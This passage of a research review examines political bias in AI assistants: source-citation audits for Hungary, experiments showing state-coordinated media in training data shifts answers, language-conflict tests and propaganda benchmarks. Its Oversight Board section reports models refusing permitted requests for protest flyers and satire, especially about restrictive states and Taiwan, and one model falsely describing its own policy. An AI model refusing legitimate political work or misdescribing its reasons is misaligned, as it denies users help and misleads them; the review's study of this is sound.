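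Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of the sources when the question was in Hungarian and 3.7% when it was in English. In English, small expatriate titles such as *Daily News Hungary* supplied twice as many sources as the entire Hungarian-language press. Results for Romania followed the same pattern, with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as the top source in English and the Romanian news channel Digi24 as the top source in Romanian.

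The center highlights that EU institutions were the most-cited source on Hungary, at 4.7%, and that the highest-ranked Hungarian newsroom, Telex, came fourth, at 2.4%. This ranking depends partly on the center's counting method, which combined all EU websites into one entry but listed each newsroom separately. In the Hungarian answers, domestic newsrooms together had about five times the EU's share.

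The assistants differed a great deal in the sources they cited. EU institutions and the Reuters news agency supplied almost a third of ChatGPT's sources on Hungary. Mistral's assistant named 518 different outlets, compared with ChatGPT's 138, but linked to only 12% of its sources. In the results for Spain, about one reply in seven named outlets without linking to them. An audit that collects only links would miss these mentions, though a newspaper gets no readers from a mention without a link.

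### When the local press is captured

A foreign news agency may be more reliable than local sources where the government or its allies control much of the press through ownership, advertising money or appointments.

Hungary is a good test of this argument because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed it for 16 years until losing the April 2026 election. According to *Hungary Media Capture Risk* (2026), regional dailies and local radio were almost entirely under pro-government control, while critical voices remained more prominent online and in political weeklies. The Reuters Institute reports that the number of foreign media companies in the country fell from 57 in 2010 to 17 by April 2026. An assistant that always preferred the newsroom closest to an event would have sent readers to many of these pro-government papers.

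But the Hungarian results don't support replacing local sources with foreign ones in general. Assistants most often recommended Telex, an outlet founded by journalists who resigned from the news site Index.hu in 2020. Its share was 3.4% in Hungarian and 1.1% in English, so English-speaking users saw less of the independent press as well as the captured press. Foreign sources can also be government mouthpieces. The Russian state agency TASS was the third most-cited source in DeepSeek's answers about Hungary.

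The higher local share in Hungarian also did not come mainly from captured outlets. The most-cited newsrooms were Telex, 24.hu and HVG. Origo, a pro-government site that all ten assistants warned against, had 1.2%. Hungary is only one country, though, and it still had independent newsrooms for a search to find. The case for foreign sources and exiled journalists is much stronger where a government has closed or blocked nearly all such newsrooms, and weak in Sweden or Australia.

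Assistants often have the information needed to make this distinction but don't seem to use it when they search. Seven of the ten assistants warned users to be careful with Index.hu because its ownership had changed, yet it was among the ten most-cited sources. Of its 50 appearances, 47 were in answers to Hungarian questions, and readers of those answers would see the warning only if they asked about the outlet.

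Making assistants follow their own warnings would also be risky. Only 16% of the warnings came with a reference that a reader could check. Some were going out of date because Hungary's public broadcaster, the outlet assistants warned about most, has been undergoing restructuring since the election.

In *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems*, the center plans an indicator that treats heavy reliance on foreign outlets and on captured ones as risks to pluralism. Both concerns are reasonable, but with a single score, an assistant could reduce its share of foreign sources by citing more captured newspapers, and its score might not worsen. Reporting the two figures separately would avoid this, but would require somebody to classify each outlet by who controls it. The center intends to do this for Hungary but had not yet done so when it published the results.

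## Experiments on how source texts and language change what a model says

Citation audits have found pro-government outlets among the sources that assistants link to. The audits can't show whether those outlets changed the answers, because an assistant might have written the same thing without them. To find out, researchers need an experiment in which they change one thing, such as the text a model learns from or the language of a question, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

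*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies on whether governments that control the press also influence language models. Five are about China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

| Study | What the researchers did | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched a public training collection for state-coordinated text | Such text is in the collection |
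| 2 | Had commercial models complete phrases typical of that text | The models have probably learned from it |
| 3 | Trained a small open model on it | It changes that model's answers |
| 4 and 5 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | The language of the question changes the answers |
| 6 | Compared the effect of language across countries | The effect is correlated with press freedom |

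Only Study 3 tests whether state media causes a change. Studies 4 and 5 test the effect of language, but the reason for that effect remains an inference.

### Official text in the training data

The team used two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. These articles ran in commercial newspapers as well as Communist Party ones. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

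The researchers looked for copies of this text in CulturaX, a training collection derived from Common Crawl, which contains about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they had in common. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Two articles counted as a match if they scored at least 0.2. Articles with 500 sequences each would reach that score by sharing 100. Research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, and another thought 95% did.

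About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, and close to the overall average among documents about football or the weather.

Many of the matching pages mixed several kinds of content, and some shared only standard phrases used by Chinese officials, so a match doesn't mean that the whole page is official news. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread elsewhere.

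The paper also reports that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. The ratio was still 12 to 1 when the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, which is a fairer comparison.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the team tested what five OpenAI and Anthropic models had memorised. It picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from other Chinese web pages. The team estimated that the state-media phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models didn't complete them just because they were easier to guess.

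A model could have learned a phrase from a foreign newspaper that quoted it, so memorisation doesn't show where the phrase came from or that such phrases affect anything else the model writes.

### Training a model on scripted news

For the training experiment, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matching the two sets by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third copy on other Chinese web pages, then gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

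The team asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, answers from the copy with it would be judged more favourable about half the time.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy trained on them gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy without extra text answered that it was. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic. But all the copies answered, with varying reservations, that local elections in China were fair.

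The copies differed only in their training text, so that text must have caused the differences in their answers. The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative, since both copies were trained on Chinese newspaper articles on similar subjects. It suggests that scripting has an effect beyond that of general state control. The match was loose, though, and the scripted articles may have contained more about the party and its leaders. The 80% figure shows how often an answer was more favourable, but doesn't show by how much.

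One of the paper's referees objected that the result was unsurprising and that the experiment was unlike real training, in which official text is a small part of a varied mixture. The authors replied that official text is not such a small part of CulturaX's text about Chinese politics, but they accept that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The scripted articles also came late in their model's training, when text tends to have more influence.

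When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Commercial models go through far more post-training, in many languages, so the effect on them could be much weaker. The experiment, which the team repeated successfully with Llama 3.1 8B, is good evidence that state-coordinated media can shift a model's answers, but it gives no reliable estimate of how far such text has shifted ChatGPT's answers.

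### From the small model to commercial ones

The scripted news had its strongest effect on the small open model's answers in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese, which shares many tokens with Chinese, and had a weaker effect in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The researchers tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to its subject, without being told which one was originally in Chinese. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

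A language model used as a judge rated the Chinese-language answer about China more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company's pair, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese.

The pattern held for questions that real people wrote. The team used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a separate sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore end up in text that users present as their own.

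The choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China, as judged by GPT-4o itself. This comparison can't separate the effect of DeepSeek's training text from that of its post-training.

### The comparison across countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. A government that controls the press in such a country can influence much of the material in that language. The sample includes every Central Asian country except Kyrgyzstan. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in both the national language and English, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

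The less press freedom a country had, the more likely its national language was to produce the more favourable answer. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the two languages produced similar answers, or the national language produced slightly less favourable ones. Differences between the languages were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude, which often avoided judging politicians.

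This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. The test also matched some countries with languages that represent them poorly. For South Africa it used Afrikaans, which most South Africans don't speak at home, so Afrikaans text is a rough guide to the country's press. The pattern did hold with several other measures of media freedom.

### Rival explanations

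Post-training could produce the same pattern. Developers may have done it most thoroughly in English, making English answers more critical of authoritarian governments. To check this, the researchers compared the national languages with Spanish and Chinese instead of English, and got similar results in all but one case (Claude Sonnet against Chinese). That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because the models may have had less post-training in Turkmen or Tajik than in English, Spanish or Chinese. Less post-training would also leave more of the original text's influence in place, so both explanations could be partly right.

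Translation is a less serious problem. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, once in each language. If translation made an answer sound kinder, it would have helped the Chinese answer in one round and the English answer in the other. Translating the questions could also affect the results, since a word like "autocrat" may be harsher in one language than in another. But answers to similar questions about Britain and the United States did not differ consistently between Chinese and English, so wording is unlikely to explain most of the Chinese result.

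The hardest explanation to rule out is that people write more politely in some languages, whatever the subject. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States and China in the national languages, and mostly found no link with press freedom. However, people may be especially respectful or proud when they write about their own government, and this may be more common where the press is less free.

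Fear may also keep people from publishing criticism. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state media control, so missing criticism fits their broader claim. A developer could filter scripted articles out of the training data, but that wouldn't add the criticism people were afraid to publish.

State control of the media is a well-supported explanation for part of the language gap, but nobody knows how large a part. A developer could settle much of this by training two large models that differ only in whether their data includes the matched documents, and giving both the usual post-training. Training large models from scratch was too expensive for the researchers. The findings also bear on the debate about training models to hold a national perspective, since in some countries much of the national text comes from the government.

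### Vaccine schedules

A study in the paper's supplement tested whether official text can influence models on a subject other than politics. The team collected the recommended ages for 1,128 childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries. It then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus when a child should receive each dose, using each country's main language but not naming the country.

The models most often gave the American schedule, between 65% and 78% of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, but even for doses where the recommended ages differed, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. This looks like dependence on foreign sources, which in this case could affect a child's health.

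For doses that the local schedule gives at a different age from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local age if the language was concentrated in one country. The estimated chance was 8% for a country with 60% of the language's speakers and about 17% for one with 98%. The result supports the idea that an institution has more influence on a model when it dominates the text in a language. That influence was limited, since GPT-4o usually gave the American age even when nearly all of a language's speakers lived in one country.

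These models are now old, and an assistant that searches the web could look up the local schedule. Parents would still be wise to name their country.

### Do current models behave the same way?

The original audits date mostly from 2023 to early 2025. Solomon Messing, one of the co-authors, has since described a replication of studies 2, 4 and 6 with current models. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable answers tended to become when given in its national language (a correlation of −0.89).

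A correlation that strong means the countries lie close to a line, but it doesn't mean the gap between free and unfree countries is large. Correlations between country averages also tend to be much stronger than those between individual answers, because averaging removes most of the noise.

The newer models completed far more of the official phrases than the older ones had. This is probably partly because larger models memorise more of everything, since completion rates for ordinary Chinese web text also rose. The models still completed official phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

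Messing also compared nine current models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages, and in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

The replication makes it hard to dismiss the language gap as a quirk of old models. It adds no evidence about the cause, because the team did not repeat the training experiment on a current model.

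### When documents in two languages disagree

Web pages that an assistant finds may contradict each other, as the English and Hindi pages about India's merchant sailors did. The audit that found these pages couldn't show whether their language determined the assistant's answer.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, used invented facts to test whether the language of conflicting sources affects a model's answer. They gave 12 models a collection of up to 34 news articles, about 25,000 words in all, in two of five languages: Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. For instance, one article named John Delcroft as the original singer of a fictional band, and another named John Ashwren. They then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again who the singer was. If the model switched names and so gave the one in the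 Chinese article both times, its answer apparently depended on the language.

The researchers told the models to answer with only the full name, and the models almost always gave one name without mentioning the other. GPT-5.2 never reported both names in 2,400 tests with short collections. Without that instruction, it reported both in 1,113 of 3,000 tests (37%), so the wording of the request accounts for much of the apparent failure to detect the conflict.

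To find preferences the models shared, the researchers estimated the odds that a model would follow one language rather than the other, counting only cases where it followed a language. The table shows 95% intervals for the long collections.

| Preference | Log-odds | Equivalent odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese over Russian | 2.54 to 4.17 | 13 to 65 |
| English over Russian | 2.01 to 3.64 | 7 to 38 |
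| German over Russian | 1.74 to 3.36 | 6 to 29 |
| Chinese over English | −0.04 to 1.28 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Turkish over English | −0.44 to 0.97 | 0.6 to 2.6 |

Odds of 1 mean no preference, so the bias against Russian is clear, though its size is very uncertain. The preference for Chinese over English may not exist, and it did not appear in short collections. The models could find facts in Russian when all the articles were in Russian, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the bias. The Cyrillic alphabet also seems an unlikely cause, since the models did not avoid Chinese characters. The researchers did not identify the actual cause.

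The paper concludes that language decided the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. This appears to be a miscalculation, because the paper divides the cases for one pair of languages by 1,200, the total for all ten pairs. Each pair has only 120 cases (four topics, six combinations of names and five question languages). For English and Russian, GPT-5 mini followed English in 93 cases and Russian in 4, so language decided 97 of the 120, or 81%. Across all models and pairs, the share was about 32%. Some of these cases are due to chance, since a model that picked names at random would also seem to follow a language half the time, but chance would not produce a split of 93 to 4.

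The models also differed in ways the shared estimates don't show. When GPT-5.2 followed a language in a comparison involving English, it followed English at least 87% of the time, whichever language the question was in. Command R7B, a small Canadian model, tended to follow the language of the question. In comparisons involving Russian, it followed Russian every time when asked in Russian and 2% of the time when asked in English.

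The articles were machine translations from English, the names were English-sounding, and most of the models were small. Östling and Kurfalı also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and more reasoning might help a model detect a conflict. None of the invented facts was about politics, so the experiment doesn't show which sources a model would follow on questions about a government. It does suggest that even when an assistant finds a local page, it may not use what the page says. If a Russian page and an English page disagree about Kyrgyzstan, the assistant may choose the English one because of its language, and the user may never learn that the pages disagreed.

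## Tests of political viewpoint and refusal

A model can show political bias in the opinions it gives about a government or in the tasks it declines. Researchers test for biased opinions by asking the model for ratings, yes-or-no answers or a choice between two accounts of an event. They test for biased refusals by giving it the same task about many governments and counting how often it declines. The two kinds of test can show opposite biases, even for the same model and government.

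### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is a group of experts that rules on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In March 2026, it sent requests about ten jurisdictions to ten models from six companies. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

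Each jurisdiction had four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole. The researchers used seven prompts for every target:

- Two requested critical material, either a flyer for a protest or a satirical limerick.
- Three requested a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
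- Two involved violence, with one requesting an argument that justified it and the other a limerick that depicted or endorsed it.

With five repeats, there were 10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5 = 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 answers. A language model then identified the refusals, agreeing with human reviewers on 97% of 390 test cases. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal.

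For flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% about the restrictive ones, so the odds of a refusal were about 3.2 times as high for the restrictive ones. The Oversight Board's estimate of this ratio rose to 8.6 after it adjusted for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. The adjusted figure is higher because the simple percentages mix models that never refuse with models that often do. Its 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the odds of a refusal were clearly higher for the restrictive jurisdictions, but how much higher is uncertain.

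The models differed greatly. The table shows the percentage of flyers and limericks that eight of them refused:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |

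A model's country of origin doesn't explain this pattern. Llama, from the American company Meta, had about as large a gap as the Chinese DeepSeek models, while Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other. Models refused requests involving violence more than 90% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions. Only Grok's refusal rate differed clearly between the groups, at 61% for the permissive group and 89% for the restrictive one.

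*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) presented the findings as what people would get from Claude's chatbot. But the researchers tested the models through cloud services, with the optional safety filters off and an instruction to follow the user's request exactly. They didn't try to reproduce what users of a chat product see.

### What else separates the two groups

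The Oversight Board concludes that models can extend restrictive speech laws to countries where those laws don't apply. Its example is a group in Brisbane that gets less help with flyers for a demonstration against events in China or Saudi Arabia.

The study didn't test that case. The flyer prompt began with a statement that there was a protest in the jurisdiction itself, so somebody would presumably hand the flyer out in Riyadh, where it could get them arrested. The requests came from an Australian internet address, but the prompts didn't mention Australia. A model that refuses to write a flyer for Riyadh might still write one for Brisbane. The limericks are better evidence, since a person can write one anywhere, but the models generally refused them less often than flyers.

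The requests for flyers about named leaders also show that speech laws can't be the whole explanation. The table gives the number of flyers each model produced in five attempts:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, UK | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
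| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Turkey enforces its laws against criticism, yet Gemini and Llama treated its president like the leader of a permissive country. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have refused 25% for Taiwan and about 3% for the others. The report's table lists those two figures next to Gemini 3 Flash, but several of its rows appear to be mislabeled, and according to the text Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

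Taiwan's laws can't explain these refusals. The models may treat anything close to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive. In that case, part of the gap between the two groups may reflect how controversial a subject is, regardless of local law.

The choice of jurisdictions makes these explanations hard to separate. The Board picked restrictive places that often come up in debates about content moderation, so models have probably learned a lot about their speech laws. The US organisation Freedom House rates all five restrictive places "not free" and all five permissive ones "free", so laws against criticism coincide with danger to protesters and a controlled press. Adding places that hold free elections but still prosecute insults to their leaders would help to separate the explanations. A shortage of satire in English is a less convincing explanation, because there is presumably little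 about Chile's president, and the models seldom refused to criticise him.

The legal explanation fits the Thai and Cambodian monarchs best. In nearly all the flyer requests about them, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned legal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. But the Oversight Board points out that models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said when refusing that it never made protest flyers about any political leader, although it made all five about Trump. The Board can't tell whether the pattern comes from the training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. It wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a law or policy has affected an answer.

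### Yes-or-no opinions

Models refused to give an opinion equally often for both groups, 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the most reluctant, while Grok, Llama and the DeepSeek models nearly always answered. A model's behaviour on one political task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, often declined to judge a government but never refused to write a flyer against one.

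When the models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, but also more likely to see no good reason to protest against a restrictive one. Many of the answers against protesting were warnings about danger rather than signs of deference. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, 133 (57%) mentioned "risk" in their reasons, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive ones. The Oversight Board scored all of them as favourable to the government, so its favourability figures mix approval with caution.

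DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China are harder to explain as caution. It answered all 60 opinion questions about Chinese targets, and every answer favoured the target, including those on job performance and support. Only 2% of Grok's answers about China were favourable, but the rate was also 2% for Chile and 3% for the US. Grok apparently gives unfavourable answers about nearly every government, so its low score for China doesn't indicate a particular bias against the country.

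### Two versions of history

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* tested models' viewpoints using 109 historical events, each involving two of four countries: the US, the UK, China and the USSR. Each prompt described the event neutrally and stated each country's position. The model could choose either position, call both equally correct, or reject both as incorrect or misleading. The researchers asked about each event three times.

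When the positions were shown without country names, GPT-4o-mini chose the American position over the Soviet one in 76% of answers, over the British one in 76%, and over the Chinese one in 81%. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also chose the American position over the Soviet one in 64% of answers.

To find the reason, the researchers changed the prompt. They asked for an unbiased answer, named the country behind each position, or swapped the two names, so that the American position was labeled as China's. The table shows the results for the US and China in percent. The last column is the share of answers that rejected both positions, which never exceeded 10% in the original test.

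| Model | US position, original test | US position, asked to be unbiased | US position, countries named | Both rejected, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 42.9 |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0 | 35.7 | 23.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 23.8 | 38.1 | 76.2 |

Asking for an unbiased answer did little. For GPT-4o-mini, the change from 81.0% to 83.3% is just one of 42 answers, because the test contains only 14 events involving the US and China. Naming the countries mattered more, but the effect varied by model. GigaChat-Max stopped favouring the US and called the positions equally correct in 62% of its answers.

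The researchers suggest that the swapped names confused the models, but rejecting both positions may have been sensible. A defence of American sanctions against China makes no sense as China's view, so a model that took both the label and the content into account should call it misleading. The swap therefore doesn't reliably test whether a model favours one country's name over the other.

The study's main weakness is that it has no standard for a fair answer. On some events, one government's account is closer to the evidence, and a model that picks it isn't necessarily biased. Language models also generated some of the descriptions and positions, which the researchers then reviewed and edited. Historians could rate the accuracy of each position without knowing which country it came from, which would show how much of the preference for the US remains after accounting for accuracy.

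Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a large effect, with all four choosing China's position at least 92% of the time. Users can evidently change the models' preferences by asking them to take a side, even though asking them to be fair barely changes those preferences.

### Do models favour their home countries?

GigaChat-Max's preference for the American position over the Soviet one suggests that models don't always favour their home countries. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Do language models favor their home countries?* In March 2025, they had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral rate six leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

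In English, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively. DeepSeek still rated Macron higher than Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the places in the survey. The model from the French company Mistral rated Macron no higher than the others did. Grok rated Zelensky very favourably, although its owner, Elon Musk, had been criticising him publicly.

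DeepSeek was more favourable to China's leader than other models were, but it didn't favour him over other leaders. That is a much weaker home bias than its successor showed in the Oversight Board's test a year later. The two results don't establish a trend, because both the model version and the questions changed.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a model that is more favourable to a leader is more likely to agree with falsehoods about them. They told the models how favourable to be towards a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false or unsupported statements. Higher favourability made DeepSeek and GPT-4o agree more with flattering statements, such as one about Putin riding bears. It had less effect on GPT-4o's agreement with damaging ones. The researchers conclude that checking a model's favourability can help predict which misinformation it will agree with. But they assigned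 the opinions, so the models may just have been following instructions. They also used only one flattering and one damaging statement per leader, so differences between the statements could explain part of the result.

When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its written reasoning included a plan to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, and its answer then declared firm support for his leadership. They interpret this as direct evidence of a rule built into the model. The reasoning suggests that DeepSeek had learned to treat the subject differently, but it can't show whether a developer wrote such a rule or the model picked up the habit from its training text.

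### Taiwan in two scripts

Questions about a territorial dispute are often in the language of one of the claimants. Li and colleagues studied the effect of language in 2024 with a dataset called BorderLines. According to *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, they asked models about disputed territories in different languages and checked whether the answers were consistent.

Mainland China uses simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. Chang and colleagues had DeepSeek and GPT-4o repeat the ratings in English and in both Chinese scripts. DeepSeek's rating of Taiwan differed significantly between all three versions, and GPT-4o's ratings mostly showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek rated China and Xi more favourably in Chinese than in English.

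The two scripts can express the same sentence, so translation is unlikely to explain all of the difference in ratings between them. A more plausible reason is that text in simplified characters comes mostly from mainland China. With so many ratings, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and ratings of Taiwan don't measure views on who should govern it.

A direct test would ask "Which country does Taiwan belong to?" in each language and script. Suppose a model answers "China" in simplified characters, "Taiwan governs itself" in traditional ones, and "its status is disputed" in English. Readers on each side of the strait would get an answer close to their own side's position and wouldn't see the other answer. But consistent answers can also be unfair, since a model that answered "China" every time would favor Beijing's position. Researchers also need to check whether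 each answer explains who controls the territory and who claims it.

Tang cites an example from Waight and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

### Rebutting foreign falsehoods

Models do better when a question contains a specific false claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or people aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

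One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and all six chatbots corrected the premise. Across all the questions, they rebutted the falsehood about three-quarters of the time.

To count as a success, an answer had to be correct from its first lines, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this was classed as "muddled". Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

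NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, this time counting a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots still failed less often than the searches. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, and Bing's summaries failed to rebut the falsehood in most cases. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still offered useful context and links.

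In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods from a Russian network in about a third of their answers. The two audits used different stories and scoring, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress precisely. Chatbots may also do worse on fresh rumours than the newer figure suggests, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories and chatbots can find such articles when they search. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce.

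All of NPR's questions were in English. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports on a study in which a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga asked four AI applications 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. These are not error rates, because an assistant can cite such a source to rebut it.

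### The Estonian propaganda benchmark

*Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the Institute of the Estonian Language's public ranking of language models, includes a test of resistance to propaganda. The institute is a state research body in Estonia, which borders Russia. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The questions were neutral, biased or manipulative, and the models could not search the web. Each answer got a score from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5.

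Anthropic's models took the top places, with Claude Fable 5 first at 95.2 on the overall scale. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers and may favour those that resemble its own. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, because disinformation experts from Propastop validated the model's judgements and models from Nvidia and Alibaba also ranked near the top. It could still affect the order of models with similar scores.

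Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) overstates this result, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often Mistral's users receive propaganda. Some of the benchmark's questions are designed to manipulate the model, and Mistral's chat product can search the web. But the weakness also appears in a NewsGuard study, cited by The Decoder, that found a misinformation rate of 36.67% for Mistral.

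### Why a model can rebut a claim and refuse a flyer

Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping. When the Oversight Board asked it whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, the model answered no and mentioned human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet in its reasoning. It evidently had enough information to write a critical flyer.

A question about a false story has an answer that the model can look up or may have learned. Developers train models to be accurate, so correcting the user is usually the safe response. A request for a flyer has no factual answer, so the model's response depends on what it has learned about political persuasion, attacks on named people and danger to the user. Post-training can make a model more cautious about these without changing what it knows about China. This would also explain how Anthropic's models can lead the Estonian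 ranking while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses to write a flyer about Xi, although the models at the top of that ranking are newer than Sonnet 4.5.

The two problems therefore need different solutions. Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about falsehoods, according to NPR. More facts are unlikely to change Llama's refusals, because it already had the criticism it declined to put on a flyer. A developer would have to decide when the danger to a user justifies a refusal, and train the model to distinguish a protest in Riyadh from one in Brisbane.

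## Surveys and experiments on the people who read the answers

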